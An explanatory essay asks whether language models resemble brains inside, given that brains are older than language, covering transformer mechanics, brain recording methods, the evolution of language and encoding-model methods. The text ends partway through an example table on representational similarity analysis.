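# Whether language models resemble brains inside, given that brains are older than language

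## What is being compared in a brain and a language model

A large language model is a computer program that learns from an enormous quantity of text to predict how a text continues, so almost everything it contains comes from language. Brains evolved for hundreds of millions of years before anyone spoke, and they already served sight, movement and memory when language arrived. When a person and a model take in the same sentences, activity inside the model predicts activity in the person's brain, even though one would expect such different histories to make the two work differently inside. *Brain-LLM Alignment Tracks Training Data, Not Typology* (2026) cites a 2022 finding by Caucheteux and King that a model's middle layers predict brain activity better than the layers nearest to the incoming words or to the outgoing prediction. Researchers often call this correspondence "alignment", but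 in AI that word usually concerns a model's goals. "Brain-model similarity" is a less ambiguous name for any measured correspondence between a model's internal activity and brain activity.

### From text to a next-word prediction

Nearly all current language models are transformers, a type of network that processes text through a stack of similar layers. GPT-2 XL is small and old by the standards of 2026, but it is a convenient example because its design is public and neuroscientists have used the GPT-2 family heavily. *Language Models are Unsupervised Multitask Learners* (Radford, Wu and colleagues, 2019) describes four models built at OpenAI, of which GPT-2 XL is the largest. It was trained on 40 gigabytes of text from about 8 million web documents. It has 48 layers and 1,542 million weights, the numbers that training adjusts.

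The program begins by cutting the text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words. *Unifying the structures of language in a neural population code* (Nastase, Zada and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of "running", which may become "run" and "ning". GPT-2 has a vocabulary of 50,257 tokens. For each token in the text, it looks up a vector of 1,600 numbers and adds a second vector that marks the token's position. The first vector is a static embedding, so "game" gets the same 1,600 numbers in a report on football as in a report on poaching.

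Each layer then revises these vectors in two steps, attention and a feed-forward step. Attention brings in the context. An attention head computes three shorter vectors from each token's vector, called the query, key and value. For the token at position *i*, the head gives every position *j* up to and including *i* a weight proportional to exp(*qᵢ · kⱼ* / √*d*), where *q* is the query, *k* the key and *d* the number of entries in each. It scales the weights to add up to 1 and takes the weighted sum of the values, so most of the sum comes from tokens whose keys fit the query well. Attention can span 1,024 tokens in GPT-2 and hundreds of thousands in recent models. After a few layers, "game" has a different vector in the football report than in the poaching report. A vector that takes the surrounding text into account is called a contextual embedding.

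The feed-forward step works on each position separately. In the notation of *Transformer Feed-Forward Layers Are Key-Value Memories* (2020), it computes

FF(*x*) = *f*(*x* · *K*ᵀ) · *V*

where *x* is the incoming vector, *K* and *V* are tables of learned weights, and *f* is a simple function that suppresses negative numbers and lets positive ones through. Each row of *K* belongs to one unit. The unit multiplies the 1,600 incoming numbers by its own 1,600 weights, adds up the products, applies *f* and outputs a single number, its activation. The matching row of *V* determines what that activation contributes to the token's vector. People who study the insides of models call these units neurons. A layer typically has four times as many of them as the vector has numbers, as *Transformer Key-Value Memories Are Nearly as Interpretable as Sparse Autoencoders* (2025) states. For GPT-2 XL that makes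 6,400 units in each layer and 307,200 in the whole model, and the weights attached to them come to nearly two thirds of the total.

The model adds the result of each step to the vector it already had, so a token's vector keeps its length of 1,600 from the bottom of the stack to the top. After the 48th layer, the model scores all 50,257 tokens against the last vector and converts the scores into probabilities for the next token. Multiplying such probabilities along a text gives the probability of the text as a whole:

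P(*s*₁, …, *sₙ*) = ∏ P(*sᵢ* | *s*₁, …, *sᵢ*₋₁)

Training adjusts the weights a little at a time to make the token that actually came next more probable. This reduces the token's surprisal, which is the negative logarithm of its probability. No one gives the model a grammar or a dictionary. Companies train current models further on human preferences, model conversations and checkable tasks, but Nastase and colleagues explain that those methods build on next-word prediction.

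*Property Neurons in Self-Supervised Speech Transformers* (2024) notes that in studies comparing a layer of a model, such as "layer 20", with the brain, "layer" usually means the output of the feed-forward step. For GPT-2 XL, that output is 1,600 numbers long, and the comparison does not directly include the 6,400 units that helped produce it.

### Neurons, cortical areas and the language network

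A biological neuron is a cell that receives signals from other neurons across junctions called synapses. Some signals raise the voltage across its membrane and others lower it. If the voltage passes a threshold, the neuron fires, sending a brief electrical pulse, or spike, down its outgoing fibre to its synapses with other cells. Brains and models have shared a vocabulary since 1943, when Warren McCulloch and Walter Pitts described neurons as logic devices that are either on or off. Their scheme was in effect the first artificial neural network, as Quanta Magazine's *AI Is Nothing Like a Brain, and That’s OK* (2025) recounts.

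The cortex is the folded sheet of tissue, a few millimetres thick, that covers most of the human brain. Neuroscientists divide it into areas either by anatomy, meaning location among the folds, or by function, meaning the job a patch does, such as responding to faces. Fedorenko, Ivanova and Regev (2024), in *The language network as a natural kind*, argue for defining language areas by function. The patches that respond to language differ in place, size and shape from one person to the next, and they lie right beside patches that do something else, so averaging many brains by location blurs neighbouring areas together. The label "Broca's area" has this problem because researchers defined it by anatomy and did not agree on the boundaries.

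Experimenters find a person's language areas with a short test called a localizer. The person lies in a scanner and reads sentences such as "nobody could have predicted the earthquake", then strings of pronounceable non-words such as "bizby" and "acworrily", which lack the meaning and structure of sentences. The brain areas that respond more to the sentences than to the non-words make up the language network. In most people it lies in the left hemisphere, on the side of the frontal lobe and along the temporal lobe. It responds when people understand or produce language, whether spoken, written or signed. Adults with damage there can lose the ability to speak or to follow speech.

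Researchers dispute whether this network deserves its name. Drijvers, Small and Skipper (2025) argue in *Language is widely distributed throughout the brain* that the localizer is circular, because researchers use it to define the network by its response to language and then report that the network responds to language. They also argue that averaging over many kinds of sentence hides activity elsewhere that occurs only with particular linguistic forms. Cory Shain and Fedorenko avoided the circularity by grouping brain regions in 1,199 people purely by which regions' activity rises and falls together, according to Stanford's *Brain scans reveal language-specific brain networks* (2026). One of the resulting groups responded strongly to language and to little else. They found nearly the same group after discarding every recording made during a language task, so the network is not a product of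 the localizer. The objection about averaging still stands, because other regions can contribute to language even if the network is stable. In *The Extended Language Network*, Wolna, Wright and colleagues (2026) found 17 further areas that respond to both written and spoken language, including parts of the hippocampus and the cerebellum. Most of the 17 responded more to language than to a hard spatial memory task, but the language-selective ones occupy under 5% of the brain's grey matter. A model that matches the language network well therefore matches a small part of the brain.

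### What the recordings measure

The brain evidence in these comparisons comes from three methods with very different scales. The figures below are from a review of the field by Zhang, Chai and colleagues (2026) in *Linguistics and Human Brain*.

| Method | What it records | Scale in space | Scale in time | Who takes part |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| fMRI | Blood oxygen, an indirect sign of neural activity | Millimetres, across the whole brain | Seconds | Healthy volunteers |
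| ECoG | Voltage at the surface of the cortex | Millimetres, under the electrodes only | Less than a millisecond | Surgical patients |
| Single-cell recording | Spikes of individual neurons | One cell | About a millisecond | A few patients |

Functional magnetic resonance imaging (fMRI) works because active tissue draws in more oxygen-rich blood than it uses, which changes the local magnetic signal. The blood responds slowly, so the signal peaks six to eight seconds after the neurons have been active. Wolna and colleagues imaged the brain once every two seconds while participants read a word every 450 milliseconds, so more than four words went by between images. For many participants, the voxels (the three-dimensional pixels of a scan) were two millimetres a side, and each voxel of that size combines the activity of hundreds of thousands of neurons.

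Electrocorticography (ECoG) uses a grid of electrodes that surgeons lay directly on the cortex, usually to locate the source of epileptic seizures before an operation. It is fast enough to follow the response to a single word. But each electrode sums the activity of many cells, and surgeons place the electrodes according to medical need. Recordings from single neurons show individual spikes, but Zhang and colleagues describe them as rare in language research and confined to small patches of tissue. fMRI alone therefore cannot support a claim about the order of events within half a second, and neither fMRI nor ECoG can support a claim about individual cells.

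### Which part of a model goes with which part of a brain

A layer of a language model is a stage of processing that contains thousands of units, whereas a neuron is one cell, so the question people sometimes ask, whether a model's layers resemble a brain's neurons, mixes up two scales. The cortex also has anatomical layers, usually six sheets of cells within its thickness, but comparisons with language models rarely concern those. There are three sensible pairings.

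One comparison is between a unit in the model and a neuron in the brain. Nastase and colleagues point out that both combine many inputs and give an output that depends on a threshold or something like it. The weights between units then correspond to the strength of synapses, and training corresponds to the changes in synapses through which animals learn. But the comparison is loose, because a unit in GPT-2 XL produces one number per token, while a neuron emits spikes in continuous time. Neurons also come in many types, while the units in a layer are all of one type.

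Another comparison is between an activation vector, such as the 1,600 numbers that a layer holds for one word, and the pattern of activity across a population of neurons. Neuroscientists call such a pattern a population code when it carries information that cannot be read from any single cell. The 1,600 numbers need not correspond one by one to neurons. Even two people who understand each other don't have brains that match neuron for neuron. The patterns can still match in their arrangement, meaning which words lie close together and in which direction one word differs from another. In some models, the vector for "king", minus the vector for "male", plus the vector for "female", lands near the vector for "queen". Most research on brain-model similarity works at this level, using an encoding model, which is a regression that predicts recorded brain activity from a language model's activations.

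Lastly, a layer can be matched to a brain area or to a moment in time. Matching to time is possible because the cortex is full of loops. A transformer passes a vector on to the next layer, but a patch of cortex can send its output back to itself and transform the same pattern again some milliseconds later, so late layers might correspond to late activity in one place. Layers and areas can be compared only by their relative order, because their numbers differ. GPT-2 XL has 48 layers and the smallest GPT-2 has 12, while Wolna and colleagues work with five core language regions in the left hemisphere. Their procedure divided all the brain's language-responsive tissue into 27 regions, after they set aside six that fell below a minimum size.

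### Four kinds of similarity

The claim that a model resembles a brain can mean at least four things, and evidence for one may not support the others.

The most literal comparison is of physical construction, and hardly anyone claims much similarity there. Nastase and colleagues argue for deep parallels between models and brains, but they acknowledge that artificial networks leave out the variety of real neurons, replace spikes with something like an average firing rate, do not strictly follow biological rules of learning, and lack well-known patterns of brain wiring. A transformer also keeps an exact record of thousands of earlier tokens, whereas a human listener must compress speech as it arrives.

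Two systems have similar representations when they encode the same distinctions and arrange them alike, whatever the systems are built from. Nastase and colleagues argue that brains and models are similar in this way because both have arrived at a distributed code in which position and direction carry meaning. They state that a successful encoding model shows that the model captures some features the brain also encodes, but does not by itself show a shared architecture or algorithm. *Cross-lingual brain-language model alignment is robust but challenges hierarchical and computational accounts* (2026) also distinguishes shared structure in the representations from shared computation.

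A brain and a model could hold the same information about a sentence but work it out in a different order. To show that they share an order, researchers would have to find that early layers correspond to early brain areas or early moments in processing, and late layers to late ones, consistently and across the cortex. Finding that a few regions are best fit by different layers would not be enough.

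Division of labour concerns which parts do which jobs. In the brain, the language network is separate from the systems that reason, plan and keep track of what other people think. Casto, Ivanova and colleagues (2025), in *What does it mean to understand language?*, propose that the language network has to pass information to those other regions before a person understands a text in any depth. Mahowald, Ivanova and colleagues (2024), in *Dissociating language and thought in large language models*, distinguish formal competence, which is knowledge of a language's rules and patterns, from functional competence, which is the ability to use language in the world. The two rely on different machinery in the human brain. Nothing in the design of a transformer sets aside some units for grammar and others for reasoning, so any separation would have to emerge in training. There are signs that some does.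 *Where Should Language Sit in a Multimodal Model* (2026) reports that when the localizer neuroscientists use to find the language network is applied to 18 language models, it picks out units whose removal harms performance on language tests far more than the removal of random units does.

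## The argument that brains older than language should differ from models made of it

### The age of brains, language and writing

The reason to expect brains and language models to work differently inside is their history. Animals have had nerve cells for roughly 600 million years, and mammals have had a six-layered cortex for roughly 200 million. The ancestors of humans split from those of macaques and baboons about 25 million years ago (Rajalingham, Kar and colleagues, 2020, *The inferior temporal cortex is a potential cortical precursor of orthographic processing*) and from those of chimpanzees about 7 million years ago (Becker, Eichner and colleagues, 2025, *Long arcuate fascicle in wild and captive chimpanzees*). Anatomically modern humans appeared 200,000 to 230,000 years ago. Writing, the form of language on which most language models are trained, is little more than 5,000 years old.

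Language is hard to date because neither speech nor signing leaves fossils, so archaeologists look for objects with a symbolic use. In *How Could Language Have Evolved?*, Bolhuis, Tattersall and colleagues (2014) identify the earliest undisputed examples as shell beads from about 100,000 years ago and engraved plaques from about 80,000 years ago, and infer that language was then a recent acquisition. Some archaeologists have preferred an even later date, because art flourished in Europe about 40,000 years ago. But *What is human language, when did it evolve* points out that people had spread out of Africa by about 70,000 years ago, and a capacity that arose after that could hardly have reached everyone.

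Miyagawa, DeSalle and colleagues (2025), in *Linguistic capacity was present in the Homo sapiens population*, extend this reasoning to set a latest possible date for the capacity for language. Every known human population has language, so the capacity must have existed before populations first separated. The earliest separation that geneticists can detect is between the ancestors of the Khoisan peoples of southern Africa and everyone else. Miyagawa and colleagues used 15 genetic studies to date it to about 135,000 years ago. The studies disagree widely, and their lower estimates range from 53,000 to 178,000 years, so the figure is a rough median. *A bounded hierarchy framework for the evolution of syntax* reports that believers in a sudden origin of syntax favour a date of about 80,000 years ago, which still fits poorly with this figure. The two dates could be reconciled if people had the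 capacity long before they used it to communicate.

Other researchers date language much earlier. Dediu and Levinson (2013), in *On the antiquity of language*, argue that Neanderthals had something like modern speech, which would make language at least as old as their common ancestor with modern humans, about half a million years ago. Lieberman (2015), in *Language Did Not Spring Forth 100,000 Years Ago*, holds that it developed over millions of years. Genetics gives early dates some support. Casten, Koomar and colleagues (2026), in *Ancient regulatory evolution shapes individual language abilities in present-day humans*, found that stretches of DNA that changed unusually fast in human ancestors, before the split from Neanderthals, are associated with how well people today use spoken language. This doesn't show that Neanderthals talked, because DNA that affects language now may have done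 something else then.

The dispute over the age of language makes little difference to a comparison with language models. If language is 135,000 years old, it has existed for about 0.02% of the history of nervous systems. If it is half a million years old, the figure is less than 0.1%, and even at three million years it would be only 0.5%.

### Old circuits with new uses

Evolution had no time to produce a brain area for reading. In 2007 the neuroscientists Stanislas Dehaene and Laurent Cohen proposed that learning to read takes over a piece of cortex that already does something similar, a process they called neuronal recycling. *From Action to Cognition* explains that the new skill needs an area with suitable properties and enough flexibility to change, and that it then competes with the old function. Faces produce equally strong activity on both sides of the visual cortex in people who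 cannot read, but stronger activity on the right in readers, because reading has encroached on the left. According to the review *The reading brain*, early versions of the hypothesis emphasised what the area itself could compute, and later versions added its long-range connections. People do not lose the old functions when they learn to read, and it remains unclear where those functions go.

Rajalingham, Dehaene and colleagues tested whether a brain that has never learned to read already has an area suited to reading. They recorded from 510 sites in the inferior temporal cortex of macaques, a late stage of the visual system that serves to recognise objects. The monkeys, which had never trained on letters, looked at four-letter English words and nonsense strings. The researchers then fitted a linear decoder, which is a weighted sum of the recorded activity, to tell the words from the nonsense.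 It classified 76% of new strings correctly. Baboons trained on the same task reached a median of 72%, and the decoder made errors on much the same strings as they did. When the researchers used 277 sites from one stage earlier in the visual system, the decoder's accuracy was only 57%. No single site distinguished words strongly from nonsense, so the information lay in the combined activity of many sites.

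The monkeys did not know what any word meant, so the experiment found a precursor for recognising spelling, not for understanding sentences. Spoken language is old enough for genes to have changed alongside it, which makes recycling older circuits within one lifetime a poor model of how it began. The evidence that language as a whole took over older circuits comes mostly from comparisons between species.

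Other primates have counterparts of several human language areas. In *Investigating the role of the left inferior frontal gyrus in language evolution*, Zhang, Song and Tan (2026) match areas 44, 45 and 47, on the side of the human frontal lobe, to areas in the macaque. Some neurons in the macaque's areas 44 and 45 become active just before the animal calls. By one measurement they cite, the left area 44 is 6.6 times larger in humans than in chimpanzees, although another method gives a much smaller difference. Size alone does not explain language, since children with abnormally small brains can still reach many of the usual developmental milestones. Zhang, Song and Tan conclude that language arose as older circuits gradually grew, became better connected and took on new functions.

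The wiring between these areas is older than language too. The arcuate fascicle is the main bundle of fibres connecting the frontal and temporal language areas. Most researchers had come to think that only humans had its branch to the middle of the temporal lobe. Becker and colleagues scanned the brains of 20 dead chimpanzees at a resolution of half a millimetre and found the branch in all of them, although a stricter method of tracing fibres detected it in only 9 of 39 hemispheres. On the left side of the chimpanzee brain, it is about 14 times weaker than the neighbouring branch to the top of the temporal lobe, whereas in humans it is about 6 times stronger. Nobody yet knows what chimpanzees use it for, but its presence suggests that evolution strengthened an existing connection as language evolved.

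Some proposals about reuse are more speculative. The computational neuroscientist Terrence Sejnowski argues that loops between the cortex and the basal ganglia, deep brain structures that learn sequences of actions, came to produce sequences of words. In *Are brains and AI converging?*, he describes language as spread across sensory and motor systems that already existed. Dehaene suggests in a book chapter that circuits for nested structures in space or geometry later took on a wider role in language.

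### The view that syntax is new

Noam Chomsky and Robert Berwick, who wrote with Bolhuis, emphasize what humans have and other animals lack. In their account, human syntax rests on one operation, called Merge, which takes two elements and forms a set from them. Merge turns "the" and "apples" into {the, apples}, which it can then combine with "ate" to form {ate, {the, apples}}. By applying repeatedly to its own output, it can produce sentences of unlimited depth. Bolhuis and colleagues argue that no other species shows evidence of such syntax and that the ability arose in a single, rapid event.

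The strongest version of this theory attributes Merge to one mutation. To test it, de Boer, Thompson and colleagues (2020), in *Evolutionary Dynamics Do Not Motivate a Single-Mutant Theory of Human Language*, separated the chance that a mutation occurs from the chance that it then spreads to everyone. Suppose that carriers of a mutation have 1 + *s* times as many offspring as other people. If the mutation starts in one member of a reasonably large population, their formula gives it a probability of about

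1 − exp(−2*s* / (2 + *s*))

of spreading to everyone. That comes to 49% for a mutation that doubles the number of offspring and 1% for a mutation that adds a hundredth. But mutations with enormous benefits hardly ever occur. When de Boer and colleagues combined the two probabilities, the likeliest history was a moderate number of mutations, each with a medium effect.

Martins and Boeckx (2019), in *Language evolution and complexity considerations*, argue that an operation can be simple to describe and still have taken several steps to evolve. Berwick and Chomsky (2019), in *All or nothing*, reply that it makes no sense to divide forming a two-member set into stages, though they accept that language as a whole took many steps to evolve.

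Even on Chomsky and Berwick's view, most of what people need for language is ancient. Bolhuis and colleagues think almost all of it existed long before the human species, including hearing and perhaps the ability to tell a "b" from a "p". They disagree with the gradualists mainly about syntax. If the brain does have a dedicated operation for building sets, a transformer starts without it and has to learn some equivalent from text. That would be another reason to expect brains and transformers to handle grammar differently.

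### The argument in numbered steps

The argument from this history to a difference inside has no standard published form. It can be reconstructed as follows:

1. The human brain processes language largely with circuits inherited from ancestors that had no language.
2. A language model starts with random weights, and text shapes almost everything it learns.
3. Systems with such different origins work differently inside.
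4. Therefore a brain and a language model work differently inside when they process language.

The premise that brains are older than language holds on any of the proposed dates for language's origin, and both the gradualists and the defenders of Merge accept most of it. The premise that models are made of language needs some qualification, because engineers choose a model's architecture and many current models also learn from images and sound, though GPT-2 learned from text alone.

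The argument depends mostly on its third premise. As a strict law the premise is false, since birds and bats evolved wings separately. Bolhuis and colleagues warn, in a different context, that knowing how a trait evolved cannot by itself explain how it works. The premise could still hold as a rule of thumb, but there are at least three reasons to think that language models might be an exception.

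### Languages adapted to brains

Christiansen and Chater (2008), in *Language as shaped by the brain*, ask why language is so easy for brains to learn, rather than why brains are so good at learning it, as most theorists had. They argue that languages evolve through culture. Each generation learns from the one before, and forms that are hard to learn or awkward to use tend to die out. The surviving forms suit the memory, perception and habits of thought that people already had. If they are right, brains shaped the language in the text used to train models.

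They also argue that genes could not have adapted to the arbitrary rules of particular languages. Languages change much faster than genes, so a rule would usually disappear before genes suited to it could spread. As people dispersed, their languages would have diverged. Genes that tracked local languages would have given different populations different innate grammars, yet a child from any population can learn any language.

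English speakers, for example, tend to put long phrases after short ones. "She left on the table the letter that had come from her sister" is easier to follow than the version with "on the table" at the end. Japanese speakers tend to put long phrases first, because their verbs come last. In each language, the preferred order reduces how much people have to hold in memory. A model that learns to predict English text will learn the English preference too, and so will encode an effect of human memory.

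Grammatical rules without an obvious use are harder to explain. In "John sees him", the word "him" cannot refer to John, and linguists in Chomsky's tradition took such rules as signs of an innate grammar. Christiansen and Chater hold that these rules may also come from general habits of learning and processing, but their critics doubt that such habits explain all of them. According to a 2008 commentary summarised in the Language Evolution and Computation Bibliography, languages did adapt to brains, but genes may also have adapted to language, and only evidence can settle how far. The genetic findings of Casten and colleagues are compatible with that view. Adaptation in both directions would make the fit between brains and language even closer, but it would also mean that some of the brain's language circuitry is younger than the first premise assumes.

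A language model can learn patterns that human limits have produced in language without sharing those limits. GPT-2 can refer back to any token in its window, so the order of short and long phrases doesn't make its processing easier, yet it will reproduce the order that English speakers prefer. Christiansen and Chater's theory is therefore a good reason to expect models and brains to represent the same distinctions, but a poor reason to expect them to arrive at those distinctions by the same process.

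### Text carries traces of its writers

Text also reflects what its writers notice, which things they associate, and how much they assume a reader knows. A program that predicts their text well has to capture many of these regularities. In a related technique called distillation, engineers train one network on the outputs of another until the two behave similarly.

In online debates about AI safety, some participants have argued that a language model is in effect a distillation of the language areas of many human brains, so its internal workings should be human-like. They cite research on brain-model similarity and the human biases that models share. Their opponents answer that a system can predict a process well without resembling it. A programmer can work out what a short Python program will print without executing machine instructions as a processor does. Learning from similar data and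 trying to predict what comes next do not guarantee a resemblance either. One participant described an idealised predictor with unlimited computing power that would meet both conditions and still represent the world in a thoroughly inhuman way. A defender of the human-like view replied that such a predictor would end up simulating entire human brains. But a system that contains a simulation of a person does not necessarily think like a person.

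Another participant took a position between these, holding that a model producing one token is doing what people do when they make a snap judgement, unlike a person who stops to work something out. The participant suggested testing this by training people and a transformer on the same partly predictable sequence and comparing their mistakes. A sceptic answered that matching mistakes could reflect similar skill, and that only examining the underlying mechanisms would settle the question. That demand is reasonable, and it applies equally to claims that models are alien.

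The sceptics could have pressed harder on a weakness in the comparison with distillation. When engineers distil a network, they often give the student the probabilities that the teacher assigned to every possible answer. Text contains only the words the writer settled on, sometimes after several drafts, without the order in which the writer's brain produced them or the alternatives the writer considered and dropped. Like the adaptation of languages to brains, the imprint that brains leave on text can explain shared representations better than it can explain a shared order of processing.

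### Few good solutions to one problem

If a problem has only a few good solutions, systems that solve it may end up alike even if they started out different. Wings are an example from biology, and brain wiring may be another. Marmosets are small South American monkeys, more distantly related to humans than macaques are. *Evolutionary Convergence of the Arcuate Fasciculus in Marmosets and Humans* reports that the marmoset arcuate fascicle connects to the lower frontal lobe in a more human-like pattern than that of some closer relatives of humans, apparently because marmosets and humans evolved this pattern independently.

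To understand "the dog chased the cat", any system has to register which animal did the chasing. It may also need to separate singular from plural, and things that can chase from things that cannot. Some researchers go further and expect all capable models to converge on similar representations of the world. Vision provides a limited precedent. Rajalingham and colleagues tested leading artificial networks for object recognition on the letter and word tasks they had used with monkey neurons. The networks passed only with their higher-level representations, much as the late stage of the monkeys' visual system succeeded where the earlier one failed.

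But convergence can produce similar shapes and functions from very different structures. A bird's wing consists of feathers on an arm, while a bat's is skin stretched between long fingers. The argument also requires that the systems face the same problem. A transformer learns to predict the next token of a finished text, whereas a listener has to work out what a speaker wants quickly enough to answer, sometimes while doing something else, such as crossing a road. Sejnowski suspects that brains also learn much of what they know by making many small predictions and correcting them, which would make the two problems more alike. The problems probably overlap most in getting from words to the meaning of a sentence, and least in deciding what to do in response.

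### Language and thought in the brain

The dispute over whether models are human-like arises partly from treating the brain as a single thing. One sceptic in the online debates accepted that models may resemble the parts of the brain that process language, and objected only to extending this to human cognition as a whole. Neuroscience provides the strongest support for that distinction.

*Language is primarily a tool for communication rather than thought* (Fedorenko, Piantadosi and Gibson, 2024) argues that people can think without language and can have good language without being able to think well. Some people with severe aphasia, who have lost nearly all ability to speak or understand speech after damage to the left hemisphere, can still do arithmetic, solve logical problems and reason about what someone else believes. In brain scans of healthy people, the language network hardly responds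 while they do sums or solve puzzles, which engage other regions. Conversely, some people with intellectual disabilities have largely intact language.

They also argue that languages look like efficient systems for communication. Frequent words tend to be short, for example, which saves speakers effort. Christiansen and Chater would expect this if use and learning shape languages over time. Bolhuis and colleagues instead regard language as a system for thought whose use in communication is secondary.

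Evidence from aphasia shows that an adult brain can carry out several demanding kinds of thought with a badly damaged language network. It cannot rule out that language helped the patients acquire those abilities in childhood, because they had usually spoken for decades before the injury.

So a language model might resemble the brain's language network but not the regions outside it. Text gives direct evidence of how people put words together but only indirect evidence of how they think. A written proof, for example, sets out the steps that worked and omits the sketches and false starts. A model might reproduce the reasoning in its training text through processes quite unlike those in the brain regions people use to reason. Even an encoding model that perfectly predicted the language network's activity would not show whether the language model reasons as those regions do.

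### Physical differences between a transformer and a brain

Similarity in physical construction is the only kind that researchers can determine by inspection. Engineers have a complete specification of a transformer, and neuroscientists know enough about neurons to compare the two.

The timing of a neuron's spikes matters. Two signals that reach a cell almost together can push it past its threshold, while the same two signals arriving further apart may not. The time that passes between tokens doesn't affect a transformer, and a unit's activation is the same whether the computer takes a millisecond or an hour to calculate it.

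The cortex has loops throughout, whereas a standard transformer has only an outer loop, in which it adds the token it has just produced to the text and runs its layers again. Sejnowski compares this loop to the one between the cortex and the basal ganglia. The resemblance is loose, because a model could use the text alone to reconstruct everything it carries from one token to the next, while a person's brain state also depends on sleep, hunger and whatever happened that morning.

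Brains also have distinct types of cells, which transformers lack. Most neurons in the cortex either excite all the cells they connect to or inhibit all of them, and inhibitory neurons come in several kinds that attach to different parts of their target cells. In a transformer, a single unit can raise some entries of a token's vector and lower others.

Models and brains also learn by different rules. During training, backpropagation works backwards from the error on the next token and calculates how a small change to each weight would have affected it. A synapse has no known access to such a calculation. It changes with the activity of the two cells it joins and with chemical signals such as dopamine. Some neuroscientists think brains approximate backpropagation in another way, and the question is still open. Synapses also go on changing throughout life, whereas a model's weights normally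 stay fixed after training.

Language models also learn from far more language than children do. By common estimates, a child has heard fewer than 100 million words by the age of 13. GPT-2's training text contains roughly 7 billion words, about 70 times as many, and recent large models have trained on trillions of tokens, tens of thousands of times as many. A child also learns by seeing and handling the things people talk about and by asking questions, while a model trained on text has only the words to learn from.

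Finally, a listener usually keeps only the gist of a sentence once it has ended, while a transformer has an exact record of earlier words. Listeners are therefore under pressure to process speech as it arrives, and *The Now-or-Never bottleneck* (Christiansen and Chater, 2015) treats this pressure as a fundamental constraint on language. Transformers have no equivalent constraint within their context window.

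### What the argument predicts

The argument from different origins is right about physical construction. Whether brains and language models are similar in other ways has to be settled by evidence from recordings and experiments. The table shows what the argument gives us reason to expect for each kind of similarity, and how much the replies change that.

| Kind of similarity | Expectation from different origins | Effect of the replies |
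|---|---|---|
| Physical construction | Brains and models differ. | None. Inspection confirms the difference. |
| Representations | Brains and models arrange words and sentences differently. | All three give reasons to expect a similar arrangement, mainly in the language network. |
| Order of processing | A model's layers do not correspond to a consistent sequence of brain areas or moments. | Only the scarcity of good solutions gives a reason to expect a shared order, and it is a weak one. |
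| Division of labour | Models do not separate language from reasoning as brains do, because they did not inherit older systems for thought. | A separation could still emerge in training if it helps a model to predict text. |

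## Predicting brain activity from learned word representations, 2008 to 2019

If brains and text-trained programs arrange words differently, as the argument from different origins suggests, numbers computed from text should predict brain activity poorly. Researchers began testing this in 2008, about a decade before they compared transformers with brains. Most used encoding models.

### Building an encoding model

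A volunteer lies in an fMRI scanner and reads or listens to a story. The experimenters know when each word appeared, so they give a language model the same words in the same order and save the activations of one layer for each word. They then use regression to predict the recordings from these activations.

In an experiment analysed by Toneva and Wehbe (2019), in *Interpreting and improving natural-language processing (in machines) with natural language-processing*, people read a word every half second while the scanner took an image every two seconds, so Toneva and Wehbe averaged the four vectors that belonged to each image. They also had to allow for the slow response of the blood. To predict the image at time *t*, they joined the averaged vectors *x* from the four preceding images into one long vector:

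*zₜ* = [*xₜ*₋₁, *xₜ*₋₂, *xₜ*₋₃, *xₜ*₋₄]

The regression uses the words from about two to eight seconds earlier and gives each delay its own weights, which allows for differences in how fast blood responds across the brain.

The next step is to find, for each voxel, the weights that best turn these vectors into the voxel's recorded activity. The usual technique is ridge regression, which picks the weights *w* that minimise

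‖*y* − *Zw*‖² + *λ*‖*w*‖²

where *y* is the voxel's activity in every image and the rows of *Z* are the vectors *zₜ*. The first term is the squared error of the prediction. The second is a penalty on large weights, and *λ* sets its strength. With a single feature *z*, the solution is Σ*zy* / (Σ*z*² + *λ*), so a larger *λ* pulls the weight towards zero. Researchers choose *λ* by trying several values on parts of the training data that they have held back.

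Huth, de Heer and colleagues (2016), in *Natural speech reveals the semantic maps that tile human cerebral cortex*, needed the penalty because they had to estimate 4,104 weights per voxel from 3,737 images per person. With more weights than images, ordinary regression can usually fit the recordings exactly, including their noise, and then fail to predict the responses to a new story.

The regression is linear for two reasons. A flexible nonlinear method could learn distinctions that the language model had not made, so its success would reveal little about the model. fMRI data are also too scarce and noisy for most nonlinear methods, as Jain and Huth (2018) explain in *Incorporating Context into Language Encoding Models for fMRI*.

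Finally, the researchers use the weights to predict brain activity for a passage they did not use for fitting, and correlate the predicted activity with the recorded activity in each voxel. A correlation of 1 means that the two rise and fall in perfect proportion, and 0 means no linear relation. Huth and colleagues tested their weights on a separate ten-minute story, during which the scanner took 290 images.

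### Brain scores and the noise ceiling

No model could predict such a recording perfectly, because part of it is noise from the scanner, the person's pulse and head movements, and passing thoughts unrelated to the story. The noise ceiling is an estimate of the best correlation any model could reach. Researchers can calculate it by playing the same passage twice, since the response to the story should repeat and most of the noise should not. If the repeatable part makes up a share *s* of the variance, the two recordings will correlate at about *s*. A perfect prediction of the repeatable part would correlate with either recording at √*s*.

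Suppose two recordings from one voxel correlate at 0.25. The ceiling is then √0.25, or 0.50. An encoding model whose predictions correlate with a recording at 0.30 reaches 0.30 / 0.50, or 60% of the ceiling. The share of variance explained is the square of the correlation, so the model explains 0.09 of the variance out of an explainable 0.25, or 36%.

Both percentages describe the same prediction, and researchers use "brain score" loosely for either, so a report can mislead if it doesn't specify which percentage it gives. Yamins, Hong and colleagues (2014), in *Performance-optimized hierarchical models predict neural responses in higher visual cortex*, predicted 48.5% of the explainable variance in the inferior temporal cortex of monkeys. For the same area, *Inconsistencies between human and macaque lesion data can be resolved* later reported a noise-corrected correlation of 0.88. That correlation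 is equivalent to about 77% of the explainable variance, while the 2014 result is equivalent to a correlation of about 0.70. Comparing 0.88 directly with 48.5% makes the later result look nearly twice as good, which overstates the difference.

The ceiling also depends on how the recordings were processed. Huth and colleagues played their test story twice and averaged the two recordings, which cancels some of the noise. In the example above, averaging would raise the ceiling from 0.50 to about 0.63. Underestimating the ceiling makes a model look better than it is.

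### Comparing distances between words

The main alternative to an encoding model is representational similarity analysis, which *Lost in Translation* (Tosato, Notsawo and colleagues, 2024) traces to a 2008 paper by Kriegeskorte and others. Researchers measure how different each pair of words is inside the model and in the brain, then check whether the two sets of differences agree. This method doesn't require fitting any weights.

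This example shows the procedure with three words. In the vectors that Huth and colleagues derived from text, "month" and "week" correlate at 0.74, and "month" and "tall" at −0.22. The other correlations in the table are invented. Dissimilarity is 1 minus the correlation.

| Pair | Correlation in the model | Dissimilarity in the model | Correlation in the brain | Dissimilarity in the brain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
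| month, week | 0.74 | 0.26 | 0.40 | 0.60 |
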